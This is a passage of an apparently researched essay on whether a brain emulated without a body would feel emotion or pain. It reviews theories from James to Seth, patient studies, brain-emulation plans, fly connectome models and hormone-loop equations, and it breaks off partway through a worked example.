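In *The James-Lange Theory of Emotions* (1927), the physiologist Walter Cannon argued against both James and the Danish physician Carl Lange, who had traced emotion to changes in the blood vessels. Cannon's first objection was that animals still showed emotion after surgery on the nerves to their organs. Charles Sherrington had cut the spinal cord and vagus nerves of dogs, which disconnected the brain from the heart, lungs and abdominal organs. One dog's anger, joy, disgust and fear "remained as evident as ever". Cannon and his colleagues removed the whole sympathetic system from cats and kept them healthy for months. When a dog barked at them, the cats hissed, growled and bared their teeth, although their fur no longer stood on end.

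Cannon admitted that nobody could say whether these animals felt anything. He still argued that they counted against James's theory, which predicts that the operations would remove most of the feeling, because the animals behaved as angrily and fearfully as ever. Other evidence in his own paper weakens this argument. Cats without a cortex can display complete fury, and some patients with brain damage have fits of laughter without feeling amused. The dogs and cats therefore show only that emotional behaviour can survive the loss of most visceral feedback. An emulation with a mechanical body might likewise act frightened, and observers would still have to decide whether it felt fear.

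Patients studied by the neurologist Henry Head provide better evidence about pain. Each had damage on one side of the thalamus. Pinpricks, painful pressure and extreme heat or cold distressed them more on the affected side of the body than on the other. Cannon pointed out that the heart and stomach cannot respond on only one side, so the difference must arise in the brain. A change in the brain can therefore make pain more unpleasant without any change in the organs. But both sides of the body shared the same visceral feedback, so these cases don't show how pain would feel without that feedback.

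Cannon proposed that a sensation gains an emotional quality when processes in and near the thalamus become active. A brain-only emulation would include all of these processes, so on his theory it should have normal emotions.

Two of his other objections look weaker now. He argued that the organs send too few signals to matter, citing a nerve to the pelvis with perhaps a tenth as many sensory fibres as outgoing ones, but most fibres in the vagus nerve lead towards the brain. He also argued that organs respond too slowly. Smooth muscle and glands take between a quarter of a second and several minutes, while people can respond emotionally to a picture within 0.8 seconds. Slow feedback could still affect a pain that lasts for days.

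His point about adrenaline has held up better. Most people injected with it noticed a pounding heart and trembling but felt no real emotion. Some said they felt "as if afraid". A smaller number became truly upset, some of them only after a conversation about sick children or dead parents. Pacing the hearts of mice with light had a similarly limited effect, making them more cautious only in risky places.

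### Damasio: a route that bypasses the body

The neurologist Antonio Damasio (1996), in *The somatic marker hypothesis and the possible functions of the prefrontal cortex*, kept James's idea that emotion involves the brain's picture of the body, but argued that the brain can produce this picture without a change in the body. In what he called the "body loop", the brain changes the organs, and signals about the change return to the insula and other regions that represent the body. In the "as if body loop", the prefrontal cortex and amygdala directly cause those regions to adopt the pattern that such signals would produce, so the brain can register a racing heart even when the heart has not sped up.

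Damasio thought the body loop came first, in evolution and in each individual's development, but that adults use the shortcut most of the time. A brain scanned from an adult mouse would already have learned what a frightened body feels like and could reproduce the pattern, but a brain that had developed without a body could not have learned it. Damasio expected real bodily changes to matter more in unusual situations, which might include a serious injury.

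His best-known evidence comes from a card game. Two decks paid $100 a card but, after penalties, lost players $250 over ten cards. The other two paid $50 a card and gained players $250 over ten cards. The 44 healthy players gradually moved to the profitable decks, but six patients with damage to the lower middle part of the prefrontal cortex kept choosing the losing decks. In a later experiment, healthy players began to sweat slightly before they chose from a bad deck, but patients with this damage did not.

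These patients had damaged brains and intact bodies, so the game does not show whether the warning signal has to travel through the body. When another researcher asked what would happen if the bodily changes themselves were altered, Damasio answered that this should usually have little effect, but that studies of spinal damage and of damage to nerves outside the brain and spinal cord suggested there might be some.

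### Feeling as a prediction about the body

More recent theories treat perception as a guess the brain makes by combining its expectations with the signals it receives. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, in *William James's theory of emotion*, defines an emotion as the meaning the brain creates for bodily sensations, given what is happening around the person. For example, she once mistook the first symptoms of flu for attraction to the man she was having coffee with. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), likewise suggests that emotions depend on the brain's guesses about what causes signals from the body. He thinks these guesses mainly serve to keep the body in a survivable state, which would explain why emotions feel good or bad.

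In the simplest version, the guess is an average of the prediction and the signal, weighted by how reliable the brain takes each to be:

guess = (w_p × prediction + w_s × signal) / (w_p + w_s)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an injured mouse's brain has just sent a command to speed up the heart and predicts a rate of 650 beats per minute. It gives this prediction a weight of 1 and the incoming signal a weight of 3.

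| Input to the emulated brain | Signal | Weight of the signal | Resulting guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed loop, with a model heart that obeys the command | 650 | 3 | 650 |
| Clamped at a resting rate | 500 | 3 | About 538 |
| Absent, and treated as a reliable reading of zero | 0 | 3 | About 163 |
| Absent, and treated as no information | None | 0 | 650 |

If the input is clamped, none of the brain's commands can remove the mismatch between the signal it predicts and the one it receives. If the input is absent, the brain might carry on with its own prediction, much as in Damasio's shortcut, or it might treat the missing signal as a sign that the heart has almost stopped. The medulla's reflexes would probably respond as they do to a loss of blood pressure, but it is unclear whether the regions involved in feeling would do the same or learn to ignore the missing signal.

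On these theories, an emulation without a body might have feelings that bear little relation to its situation, rather than being calm or numb.

### Living matter and simulated signals

Seth also defends a more radical view, biological naturalism, on which only living systems can be conscious, though not necessarily all of them. He argues in part that a neuron's signalling is hard to separate from the processes that keep it alive. For example, some neurons may fire partly to prevent a build-up of damaging chemicals, and nitric oxide, which carries signals between neurons, diffuses freely through cell membranes. Living cells also continually rebuild themselves, unlike computers. Seth connects this self-maintenance to the brain's regulation of the body, and through that to feeling.

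If Seth is right, a simulated heart and adrenal glands would not give an emulation feelings, because the emulated brain would not be alive either. This differs from the claim that a brain needs a body. Seth allows that living brain tissue might be conscious without one, and he suggests cerebral organoids, small clumps of brain tissue grown in a laboratory, as a test case. He says his argument is not watertight.

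Functionalists hold that a mental state depends on what a system does, not what it is made of. A well-known argument for this view is to imagine replacing a person's neurons one at a time with silicon parts that respond to every input exactly as the originals did. The person's behaviour would never change, and it seems odd that consciousness would fade unnoticed. Seth replies, following the philosopher Ned Block, that the argument assumes its conclusion. If consciousness depends on the material, the person's experience would change, whether or not they noticed. He also doubts that any silicon part could match a living neuron so exactly.

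The two sides also disagree about what a simulation can achieve. Seth points out that nothing gets wet inside a computer that simulates the weather. *Contra Anil Seth on AI Consciousness*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, counters that a simulated calculator does add. Both examples are correct, and Seth agrees that simulating a computation can be enough to carry it out. The remaining question is whether simulating feeling would produce it, as with addition, or only represent it, as with rain.

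Critics have also asked which property of living things is supposed to matter. In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, Kleiner considers the view indispensable to a balanced debate but argues that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems. In *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel distinguishes two versions of biological naturalism and finds neither entirely compelling.

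Functionalism does not imply that a brain-only emulation would feel what the original mouse felt. The argument from replaced neurons assumes that every part receives its normal input. A functionalist can say that correctly simulated bodily signals would be as good as real ones and still expect absent or clamped signals to change what the emulation feels. Seth agrees that if computation is enough for consciousness, a virtual body should be enough too.

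James, Cannon and Damasio did not write about emulations, so most of the entries in the table are inferences from their theories.

| Position | No bodily feedback | Realistic closed-loop feedback |
|---|---|---|
| James | Little or no emotion, though the sensation of pain might remain | Normal emotion |
| Cannon | Normal emotion | Normal emotion |
| Damasio | Mostly normal emotion in a brain copied from an adult; larger effects in unusual situations | Normal emotion |
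| Barrett, and Seth on emotion | Emotion that may not fit the situation | Close to normal, if software can feel |
| Biological naturalism | No feeling | No feeling, unless the system is in some sense alive |
| Functionalism | Depends on how far the brain's activity departs from normal | The same feelings as the original animal |

Patients cannot settle the dispute over biological naturalism, because every patient is alive. They can help to choose between the first four positions.

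### Spinal cord injury

A complete break in the spinal cord at the neck cuts off nearly all sensation from the trunk and limbs, as well as the brain's control of the sympathetic nerves. James's theory predicts that such an injury weakens emotion, and that higher breaks weaken it more because they disconnect more of the body from the brain.

George Hohmann, a psychologist who was himself paraplegic, reported this pattern in *Some effects of spinal cord lesions on experienced emotional feelings* (1966). He interviewed 25 men with spinal injuries and asked them to compare their emotions before and after the injury. They described weaker fear, anger and sexual excitement, and the change was greatest in men whose injuries were highest on the spinal cord. Some said they still shouted and swore when something made them angry, but without the heat they used to feel. James thought an observer might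 miss this difference between display and feeling in Strümpell's patient.

But the men also said that they had become more sentimental and cried more easily, which does not fit a general loss of emotion. They were comparing their present feelings with memories from before their injuries, and Hohmann had no comparison group. Age, disability and a quieter life could all have reduced their anger or fear.

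Chwalisz, Diener and Gallagher (1988), in *Autonomic arousal feedback and emotional experience*, added comparison groups, including disabled people without spinal injuries. The people with spinal injuries still reported intense emotions, and some felt certain emotions, including fear, more strongly than before they were injured. The researchers concluded that people do not need to perceive their bodily arousal to feel emotion, although it may make some emotions stronger. These results are hard to reconcile with James's main thesis but not with his weaker claim.

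Brain scans give some evidence that spinal cord injury changes emotional processing without abolishing it. In *Emotional and autonomic consequences of spinal cord injury explored using functional brain imaging*, Nicotra, Critchley and colleagues (2006) scanned seven patients and seven healthy people as they viewed angry faces, one of which was sometimes paired with a painful shock to the arm. The shock hurt everyone and activated the insula and other pain-related regions in both groups. When the patients saw the face that warned of a shock, they had more activity than the healthy group in some regions involved in pain and threat, and less in parts of the prefrontal cortex. These differences should be treated with caution because the groups were so small.

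Many people with spinal cord injuries have lasting pain that they feel below the injury, even when the injury is complete. When it is complete, the pain must depend on activity above the injury. In some patients, the loss of input from the body seems to help cause the pain. This is a reason not to assume that cutting off bodily input would prevent pain in an emulation.

### Pure autonomic failure

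In pure autonomic failure, a rare disease of adulthood, the autonomic nerves outside the brain and spinal cord degenerate. Blood pressure falls when a patient stands up, and the heart and sweat glands barely respond to stress. Many of the nerves that carry sensation to the brain survive, so the brain still receives signals from a body that hardly reacts. The patient's condition is therefore closer to that of an emulation with clamped bodily input than to that of one with no bodily input.

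Critchley, Mathias and Dolan (2001), in *Neuroanatomical basis for first- and second-order representations of bodily states*, compared patients with healthy people during demanding tasks. The patients had different activity in the brainstem and parts of the cortex, and subtly impaired emotional responses. In 2002 the same researchers taught patients and healthy people to expect something unpleasant after certain images. The patients' insula and amygdala responded less to these images.

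In *Social and motivational functioning is not critically dependent on feedback of autonomic responses* (2004), Heims, Critchley and colleagues tested whether these changes affect everyday emotional abilities. The patients did not have the difficulties that some theories predicted. They played Damasio's card game as well as healthy people, even though their bodies could not produce the normal warning response.

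This result fits Damasio's shortcut, but it also fits the simpler explanation that people can play the game well without any bodily signal, real or imitated. Playing a card game well also doesn't show that a person feels anxious about losing. The studies suggest that feelings may weaken slightly when the body stops reacting, but they provide no evidence that emotion disappears. The studies were small and did not focus on lasting pain.

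An emulation with its heart signal clamped at a resting rate might be in a similar position. If so, clamping would weaken its fear slightly at most. But the comparison is imperfect, because the disease develops over years and gives the brain time to adjust.

### Locked-in syndrome

People with locked-in syndrome are awake and aware but can move little more than their eyes. The usual cause is a stroke in the front of the pons, in the brainstem, which cuts the pathways from the brain to the muscles. Many patients can still feel touch and pain, and their hearts and hormones still respond to the brain. They resemble an emulation that has most of a physiological body but lacks much of a mechanical one.

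Bruno, Bernheim and colleagues (2011) invited 168 members of a French patients' association to take part in *A survey on self-assessed well-being in a cohort of chronic locked-in syndrome patients*, and 91 responded. Of the 65 patients in the main analysis, 47 said they were happy and 18 unhappy. Those who had lived with the syndrome for longer were more likely to be happy. The most miserable patients may have died or declined to answer, so the true share of unhappy patients could be higher.

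Both answers count against the idea that strong or lasting feelings need feedback from moving muscles. The unhappy patients suffered even though they could not grimace or flinch normally, and some locked-in patients were conscious for months or years before anyone realised it. A brain-only emulation would be even harder to judge, because it could not answer a questionnaire with eye movements.

### Cortex cut off from the body and the rest of the brain

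Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy in children with a hemispherotomy, an operation that disconnects a large part of the cortex, often a whole hemisphere, but leaves it in place with its blood supply. The disconnected tissue no longer receives signals from the body or the rest of the brain, apart from smell in some cases, and it cannot control movement.

*Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex* (Colombo, Favaro and colleagues, 2025) examined scalp recordings of brain activity from ten children before and after such surgery. Seven had a whole hemisphere disconnected, and three had a large region towards the back of one hemisphere disconnected. The children were awake during both recordings, and the second was made between seven months and almost three years after the operation.

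The researchers measured how quickly the power P of the brain's electrical activity falls as its frequency f rises. On logarithmic scales the relationship is roughly a straight line:

log P(f) = a + b × log f

The slope b is called the spectral exponent. Activity at 10 cycles per second has a hundredth of the power of activity at 1 cycle per second if b is −2, and a thousandth if b is −3. The exponent usually becomes more negative in deep sleep and under many anaesthetics, when slow waves dominate.

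After surgery the exponent became more negative in the isolated cortex of all ten children. Colombo and colleagues compared the results with recordings from 44 children without neurological problems. The exponent in the isolated cortex fell between those of the two deeper stages of non-dreaming sleep, while the exponent on the connected side stayed close to that of wakefulness. But the slow waves in the isolated cortex were smaller on average than in real deep sleep, and there were no sleep spindles, which are short bursts of activity that depend on the thalamus.

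The researchers regard this as provisional evidence that the isolated cortex has little or no awareness. They note that people sometimes report dreams after waking from deep sleep, so slow waves do not rule out experience. The cortex was also abnormal before surgery. Its activity already resembled light sleep, although it became much slower after the operation.

Earlier brain imaging was more compatible with awareness in the isolated hemisphere. *Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization and lower level of consciousness* (Blauwblomme, Demertzi and colleagues, 2020) describes scans of two boys about three years after surgery. In the isolated hemispheres, regions that normally work together still had coordinated activity despite low blood flow, but such networks can also persist in coma and under anaesthesia. The team also used a computer program trained on 45 patients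 with severe disorders of consciousness, some minimally conscious and the others unresponsive. It rated the isolated hemispheres as less likely than the healthy ones to belong to a minimally conscious patient. The program is a crude guide to awareness in either hemisphere, because it sorts patients into these two groups and both boys were awake and attending school.

Surgeons had cut the isolated cortex off from the thalamus and from the brainstem neurons that keep it awake. An emulation of the whole brain would include both, so it would not necessarily fall into a similar sleep. Blood still carried hormones and glucose to the isolated tissue, so its slow waves do not show what happens when those are missing.

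Older experiments on cats come closer to an emulation's situation. In the 1930s, the physiologist Frédéric Bremer found that after he cut between the brain and the spinal cord, the cortex still alternated between waking and sleeping patterns. When he cut higher, through the midbrain, the cortex stayed in a sleep-like state. Staying awake therefore seems to depend more on the brainstem than on signals from the spinal cord. The cats with the lower cut still received signals through the nerves of the head, including the vagus. A brain-only emulation would lack these signals unless a programmer supplied them.

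An observer could use Colombo's measure to check an emulation directly. If its cortex produced constant slow waves, it might show no distress only because it was in something like deep sleep, and better input could wake it and leave it in pain.

### What the patients kept, and how long they had to adapt

None of these patients had a brain without a body, as the table makes clear.

| Group | What the brain lost | What it kept | Main finding |
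|---|---|---|---|
| High spinal cord injury | Most sensation from below the neck, and control of the sympathetic nerves | The vagus nerve, sensation from the face, and hormones and immune signals in the blood | Weaker fear and anger in Hohmann's interviews; strong emotions in later work |
| Pure autonomic failure | Most automatic responses of the heart, blood vessels and sweat glands | Much of the sensation from the body, movement, and most hormones | Subtle changes in emotion; normal play in the card game |
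| Locked-in syndrome | Nearly all voluntary movement | Often sensation, along with automatic and hormonal responses | 47 of 65 happy and 18 unhappy |
| Isolated cortex | All nerve connections except smell in some cases, including those with the thalamus and brainstem | Blood supply | Activity resembling deep sleep in all ten children |

Sherrington's dogs lost more visceral feedback than most of the patients, but they still had sensation from their heads, hormones and a blood supply from a living body. An emulation with no simulated inputs would have none of these. If the brain needs only one source of bodily information, patients who have lost some sources but not all would appear almost normal, and studying them would tell us little about the effects of losing every source.

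The adults also had a lifetime of bodily experience, as an emulation copied from an adult mouse would. Nobody knows how long the learning from that experience would last without a body to refresh it.

A more serious problem is that most of these studies took place months or years after the loss, long enough for the brain to adapt. An emulation would begin with synapses tuned to a working body but would lack that body's signals from the first moment. The early period after an injury would be a better comparison, but patients are then also coping with shock, surgery, strong drugs and frightening news.

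A spinal anaesthetic comes closer because it acts quickly. Within minutes it can block sensation from the lower half of the body, along with some of the sympathetic nerves, in a patient who is awake and can still talk and feel worried. Anaesthetists have found that these patients tend to become drowsy even without a sedative, perhaps because fewer signals reach the brain. A sudden loss of input might therefore lower alertness before it does anything else. But the patients keep the rest of their bodily feedback and know that the numbness will wear off.

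When later researchers kept cats and dogs alive for weeks after cutting through the midbrain, the cortex gradually regained some periods of wakeful activity. An emulation might recover similarly if its synapses could change as a living brain's do. If the programmers fixed its synapses at their scanned values, it could not relearn anything, and its response to losing its body might stay as it was in the first hours.

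## What brain models and emulation plans include of the body

The builders of an emulation decide which bodily signals its brain will receive. The main plans treat most of these signals as optional, and the working models omit nearly all of them.

### The body in the 2008 roadmap

Sandberg and Bostrom proposed a system with three parts. A brain emulator runs the brain model, a body simulator turns the model's motor signals into movement and sends sensory signals back, and an environment simulator supplies the surroundings. The body simulator might also report some internal conditions, such as glucose level.

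They distinguished an adequate body, which gives the emulation enough of the right information to function and act, from a convincing one, which feels almost the same as the original. They expected early emulations to need only an adequate body, and concluded that the body was unlikely to delay the project. They drew the same distinction for the surroundings, and thought a convincing environment might matter only for keeping emulated people and other mammals mentally well over long periods. They did not make this link to mental wellbeing for the body, although the experiments on hunger and immune signals suggest that it applies there too.

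Sandberg and Bostrom listed nutrients, hormones, salt, dissolved gases and possibly immune signals as bodily influences on the brain, and thought it "somewhat likely" that an emulation would need them. They estimated that human metabolism involves about 2,000 to 2,500 chemicals. Most of these chemicals' levels change no faster than about once a second, so simulating them takes little computation compared with simulating neurons. They thought simple models of nutrients and hormones could be enough for a realistic response to hunger and eating.

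That estimate covers small molecules such as glucose and corticosterone. Cytokines and leptin are proteins, and Sandberg and Bostrom warned that modeling protein interactions would be more complex, with perhaps 650,000 interactions in humans. They also limited the task to substances that pass from the blood into the brain. Some immune signals reach the brain through the vagus nerve instead, so a model of blood chemistry alone would miss them.

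They proposed activating the simulated body's nociceptors whenever a force or temperature became excessive, but thought that pain from simulated inflammation "may be unnecessary verisimilitude". A mouse emulated on this plan might feel a surgeon's cut but not the soreness of the following days. Sparing the mouse that soreness would probably be kind, but it conflicts with one use they foresaw for emulations, testing biomedical ideas on virtual animals. It would be pointless to test the anti-inflammatory drug carprofen in a mouse with no inflammation to treat. They also thought that concern for animal welfare might one day extend to emulated animals, an idea that Sandberg later developed into an ethical rule.

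A scan of the brain alone would miss part of the nervous system. Sandberg and Bostrom worried mainly about the spinal cord, which holds some of an animal's learned control over its movements. They thought a generic cord might adapt to the emulated brain, but that this could take months of the emulation's own time, during which its body would be almost paralysed. They had a similar concern about the autonomic ganglia, which include the sympathetic relays between the spinal cord and the heart. A programmer who added a model heart would therefore have to connect it through a substitute for those relays.

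### The 2025 criteria for a minimal emulation

Neuromodulators are substances that change how neurons respond to other signals. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom thought it "probably crucial" to model all their interactions, because neuromodulators affect mood, consciousness and learning. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues found in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* that most models still left neuromodulators out. They are hard to measure, and researchers have sensors for only a small fraction of the hundreds of them.

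Zanichelli and colleagues also define what a model must have to count as an emulation. They grade models on seven scales: the accuracy of the wiring, the share of neurons included, the variety of cell types, plasticity, the detail of each neuron, neuromodulation and time resolution. Their "minimal brain emulation" level requires a complete, verified wiring diagram, connections that can grow and disappear, and several neuromodulator systems that interact through feedback. They treat a model's accuracy as a separate question, so a model can reach this level without being accurate.

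None of the seven scales covers organs or blood. The scale for the share of neurons extends beyond the brain to roughly the whole body, but only for neurons. A model could include every neuron in a mouse, including those in the autonomic ganglia, and reach the top of all seven scales without a heart or an adrenal gland.

Zanichelli and colleagues do name hormones among the signals that an emulation with a body would have to receive. To find out which details are essential, they would compare a model's activity and behaviour with the animal's, then add whatever is missing. This method could show that an emulated mouse without corticosterone behaves abnormally, but not whether it feels worse. Their review excludes consciousness and ethics.

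### A fly that eats without being hungry

In March 2026 the company Eon Systems released a video of a simulated fruit fly that walks towards slices of banana, stops to groom dust from its antennae, and then eats. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a brain model of about 140,000 simplified neurons and a mechanical body model with 87 joints, based on an X-ray scan of a real fly. The two exchange signals every 15 milliseconds. Events in the virtual world activate sensory neurons, the activity spreads through the brain model, and a few neurons that Eon's team picked by hand set the fly's speed and direction or start it grooming or feeding. Separate controllers, which the team had trained to imitate real flies, control the legs.

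The brain model comes from Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*. Every neuron in it follows the same two equations:

τₘ dv/dt = v₀ − v + g

τₛ dg/dt = −g

Here v is the neuron's voltage, v₀ is its resting voltage of −52 millivolts, and g is the input from other neurons. When v passes −45 millivolts, the neuron fires and resets. Each incoming spike changes g by an amount that depends on the number of synapses between the sending and receiving neurons.

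The equations have no term for hormones or blood sugar, and no variable that changes slowly. The time constants τₘ and τₛ are 20 and 5 milliseconds, so the effect of an input fades within a fraction of a second unless a loop of neurons keeps itself firing. Hunger builds up over hours, and nothing in a neuron of this kind could record when the fly last ate.

Taste alone makes the simulated fly approach food. Sugar activates taste neurons, and the signal passes through other neurons to those that slow the fly, turn it, and extend its proboscis (the feeding tube). In a living fly, the response also depends on hunger. *Neural basis of hunger-driven behaviour in Drosophila* describes nutrient sensors in the brain and other tissues, and neuromodulators that temporarily reconfigure the circuits, so that the same taste can lead to feeding in a hungry fly but not in a full one. Eon acknowledges that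 its model largely lacks internal state, learning and hormonal changes. A meal would therefore do little or nothing to reduce the simulated fly's response to more food.

Shiu's team in a sense built a hungry fly's response to sugar into their model from the start. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues, 2026) explains that the team had one free setting, the strength of a single synapse, and chose it so that sugar would activate the motor neuron that lifts the proboscis.

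Water gives a similar result. Living flies extend the proboscis to water when they are thirsty. In Shiu's model, water always activates the motor neuron. Minnick and colleagues used the same neuron settings with the wiring of a different fly, and in their model water alone never activated the motor neuron. Neither model's response to water depends on thirst.

Injured mice eat less because bodily signals and the brain's sickness and threat circuits suppress their appetite, so food intake can serve as a marker of pain. Eon's fly has no comparable state. It would probably keep eating after an injury as long as it could reach the food, so a normal appetite would not be evidence that it was well.

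### A fly's walk from a worm's wiring

About two weeks after Eon's announcement, a team led by the biologist Bing Wen Brunton published a model meant as a warning, according to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. The team connected the wiring diagram (connectome) of the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, to a simulated fly body. Signals from the fly's joints went to the worm's sensory neurons at random. The team then used reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, to teach an artificial neural network to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces on the fly's legs.

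The result, called a digital sphinx, walked much like a real fly. Worms have no legs, so the instructions for walking cannot have come from the worm's wiring. The trained network had learned them from recordings of flies. When something between a brain model and the body has learned to produce lifelike behaviour, that behaviour is therefore poor evidence that the brain model is correct.

*No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* argues that a short script (groom if dusty, feed if there is sugar, otherwise walk) would have produced much the same video of Eon's fly, because the body's controllers could already make it walk and groom. Philip Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering, told The Transmitter that the simulated fly was "not a full blown copy of a fly".

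The brain model has better support than the video does. Shiu and colleagues used it to predict which of 106 cell types would make a fly extend its proboscis, then activated those cells in living flies. Of the 11 types the model picked out, 10 made the flies extend the proboscis. This is good evidence about a feeding circuit, but not about hunger or pain.

A mechanical body might restore behavioural signs of pain, such as limping or grimacing, but its controllers could produce these signs whatever the emulated brain was doing. This might happen in an emulated mouse if programmers trained the controllers on recordings that included injured mice. One check, which the neuroscientist Benjamin Cowley recommends for fly models, is to replace the brain's real wiring with random connections. If the mouse still limped, the limp would not be evidence about the emulated brain.

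Training can also involve the whole brain model. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) uses the fly's wiring as the structure of a controller that learns to move a simulated body. After the release of a male fly's complete wiring in 2026, hobbyists connected it to video games, and at least one commenter suggested that people were torturing a virtual fly. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, replied that virtual fly brains are not conscious, and that most of the demonstrations do not run a full loop from sensation to movement. The lack of a full loop is a good reason not to read feelings into what the fly does on screen, but it doesn't settle whether virtual fly brains are conscious.

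### Whole nervous systems without organs

Eon's fly has no nerve cord, the insect equivalent of a spinal cord, but two models from late 2026 do. Minnick and colleagues simulated 172,433 cells from one female fly in a walking body, using two fixed rules to link the network to the body and no training. The simulated flies reached 95 percent of 32 odour sources, compared with 18 percent when the team scrambled the wiring, so the model seemed to pass the kind of test Cowley recommends.

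In *The cyborg fly*, Muñoz Arias (2026) rebuilt this model to find out what the wiring contributed. The rebuilt fly found fewer sources, 22.8 on average, but the version with scrambled wiring again did much worse. One of the fixed rules steered the fly by comparing the odour on its left and right, and the network supplied only one number, for how attractive the odour was. With the rule switched off, the fly found 1.9 sources, no more than it would by wandering at random. With the number fixed at an attractive value, the fly found 22.9 sources with the scrambled network and 23.5 with the intact one. A comparison with scrambled wiring can therefore exaggerate how much of a behaviour comes from the brain model.

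Minnick's team also taught their simulated flies to avoid an odour. In living flies, dopamine released during punishment weakens certain synapses, and the team imposed the same weakening as the simulated flies foraged. All 20 flies reached the odour before training, and none did afterwards. Learned avoidance is some of the better evidence that a living animal found an experience unpleasant, as in the experiments on hunger and pain. Here, however, the programmers supplied the punishment signal, not the model's own dopamine neurons, and the flies learned to avoid the odour without anything harmful happening to them.

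Both models used a wiring diagram that includes many of the fly's connections with its organs. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* identifies about 220 neurons linked to the internal organs and circulation, several types of hormone-releasing cell, sensory neurons from the gut and the aorta, and nociceptors in the abdomen. But the simulated bodies have no gut or aorta, so the input from these organs is absent. The two teams simulated senses such as smell, vision, taste and touch, but not input from the abdominal nociceptors.

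Muñoz Arias kept an exact account of the energy that the simulated muscles and motors used, and wrote that their energy supply "plays the role of metabolism". This metabolism is very limited, because the fly doesn't get the energy from food and doesn't become hungry when it uses it up.

### The models compared

In the table, "none" means that the named source describes no such component. Muscles do not count as internal organs.

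| Model | Nervous system | Body | Internal organs | Hormones and neuromodulators | Internal states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm models reviewed by Zanichelli and colleagues | *C. elegans* neurons | Mechanical | None | Largely omitted | None |
| Larval zebrafish models reviewed by Zanichelli and colleagues | Selected circuits | Mechanical in some | None | Largely omitted | None |
| Mouse models reviewed by Zanichelli and colleagues | Circuits of the cortex | None | None | Largely omitted | None |
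| Shiu and colleagues | Fly brain | None | None | None | None |
| *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* | Fly brain wiring in a trained controller | Mechanical | None | None | None |
| Eon Systems | Fly brain | Mechanical | None | Largely missing | Largely missing |
| Digital sphinx, reported by The Transmitter | Worm wiring | Mechanical, from a fly | None | None | None |
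| Minnick and colleagues | Fly brain and nerve cord | Mechanical | None | None, apart from an imposed dopamine-like learning signal | A learned attraction to or avoidance of an odour |
| Muñoz Arias | Fly brain and nerve cord, from two flies | Mechanical, for walking or flight | None | None | None; energy use has no effect on the brain |

The mouse models are the furthest from what a study of pain would need. As of September 2025, the largest piece of mouse brain that researchers had densely mapped was a cubic millimetre of visual cortex with about 120,000 neurons. A model of the cortex has no heart or adrenal glands. It also has no hypothalamus or medulla, so it lacks the CRH and vagal neurons whose activity an observer might measure instead.

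## Connecting a simulated heart, adrenal axis and metabolism

Physiologists have modelled organs with equations for decades, and a programmer could start from those equations to give an emulated mouse a physiological body. Most of the published models include a crude stand-in for the brain. *Major depressive disorder and bistability in an HPA-CNS toggle switch* represents central nervous system activity as a single variable. *A Model of Blood Pressure, Heart Rate, and Vaso-Vagal Responses* (Raphan, Cohen and colleagues, 2016) uses a central signal for the "desired" blood pressure.

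The emulated brain would replace these stand-ins. The programmer would have to convert the firing of its neurons into hormone release and heartbeats, and convert hormone levels and blood pressure back into input for particular neurons.

### A hormone loop that makes its own pulses

A rat's adrenal glands release corticosterone in roughly hourly pulses, which are largest around the time the animal wakes. Walker, Terry and Lightman (2010), in *Origin of ultradian pulsatility in the hypothalamic–pituitary–adrenal axis*, used a mathematical model to find out whether the brain has to set this rhythm. They held the supply of CRH from the hypothalamus constant and followed three quantities: ACTH (a), corticosterone (o) and the density of glucocorticoid receptors in the pituitary (r). Johnson, Taranets and colleagues (2019), in *Existence and stability analysis of solutions for a ultradian glucocorticoid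 rhythmicity*, write the equations as

da/dt = CRH / (1 + p₂·o·r) − p₃·a

dr/dt = (o·r)² / (p₄ + (o·r)²) + p₅ − p₆·r

do/dt = a(t − τ) − o

The product o·r represents corticosterone bound to its receptors. In the first equation, CRH makes the pituitary release ACTH, bound corticosterone reduces that release, and ACTH breaks down at the rate p₃. In the second, bound corticosterone increases the production of receptors. In the third, corticosterone depends on the level of ACTH a short time τ earlier, because the adrenal glands don't store the hormone and have to make it.

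This delay can produce pulses. ACTH overshoots before enough corticosterone has reached the pituitary to restrain it, then falls too far before the corticosterone has cleared. With a moderate, constant supply of CRH and a long enough delay, both hormones keep rising and falling about once an hour. With very little or very much CRH, they settle at constant levels.

Walker, Spiga and colleagues (2012), in *The Origin of Glucocorticoid Hormone Oscillations*, tested this prediction by infusing CRH into rats at a constant rate during the part of the day when their corticosterone normally does not pulse. At 0.5 micrograms an hour, corticosterone pulsed 0.89 times an hour on average, which did not differ significantly from the natural rhythm. At two higher doses, corticosterone rose and stayed high.

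An emulated mouse with this kind of adrenal axis would have hormone pulses even if its CRH neurons fired steadily, so one high reading might only be the peak of an ordinary pulse. Rankin, Walker and colleagues (2012), in *Characterizing Dynamic Interactions between Ultradian Glucocorticoid Rhythmicity and Acute Stress*, also used data from rats that heard ten minutes of loud noise. Corticosterone rose more if the noise came while a pulse was rising than while one was falling. In their model, a burst of CRH adds to a rise already under way but must counteract a fall. The same outflow from an emulated brain could therefore produce a large or a small hormone response, so a researcher would need to repeat a simulated injury at several points in the pulse.

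### One stress episode, closed and clamped

The equations also show what clamping corticosterone does. The example below uses parameter values from Johnson and colleagues (p₂ = 15, p₃ = 7.2, p₄ = 0.05, p₅ = 0.11, p₆ = 2.9) and an invented episode in which CRH rises from 1 to 10 and later returns to 1. With these values the hormones settle at steady levels instead of pulsing, which keeps the arithmetic simple.

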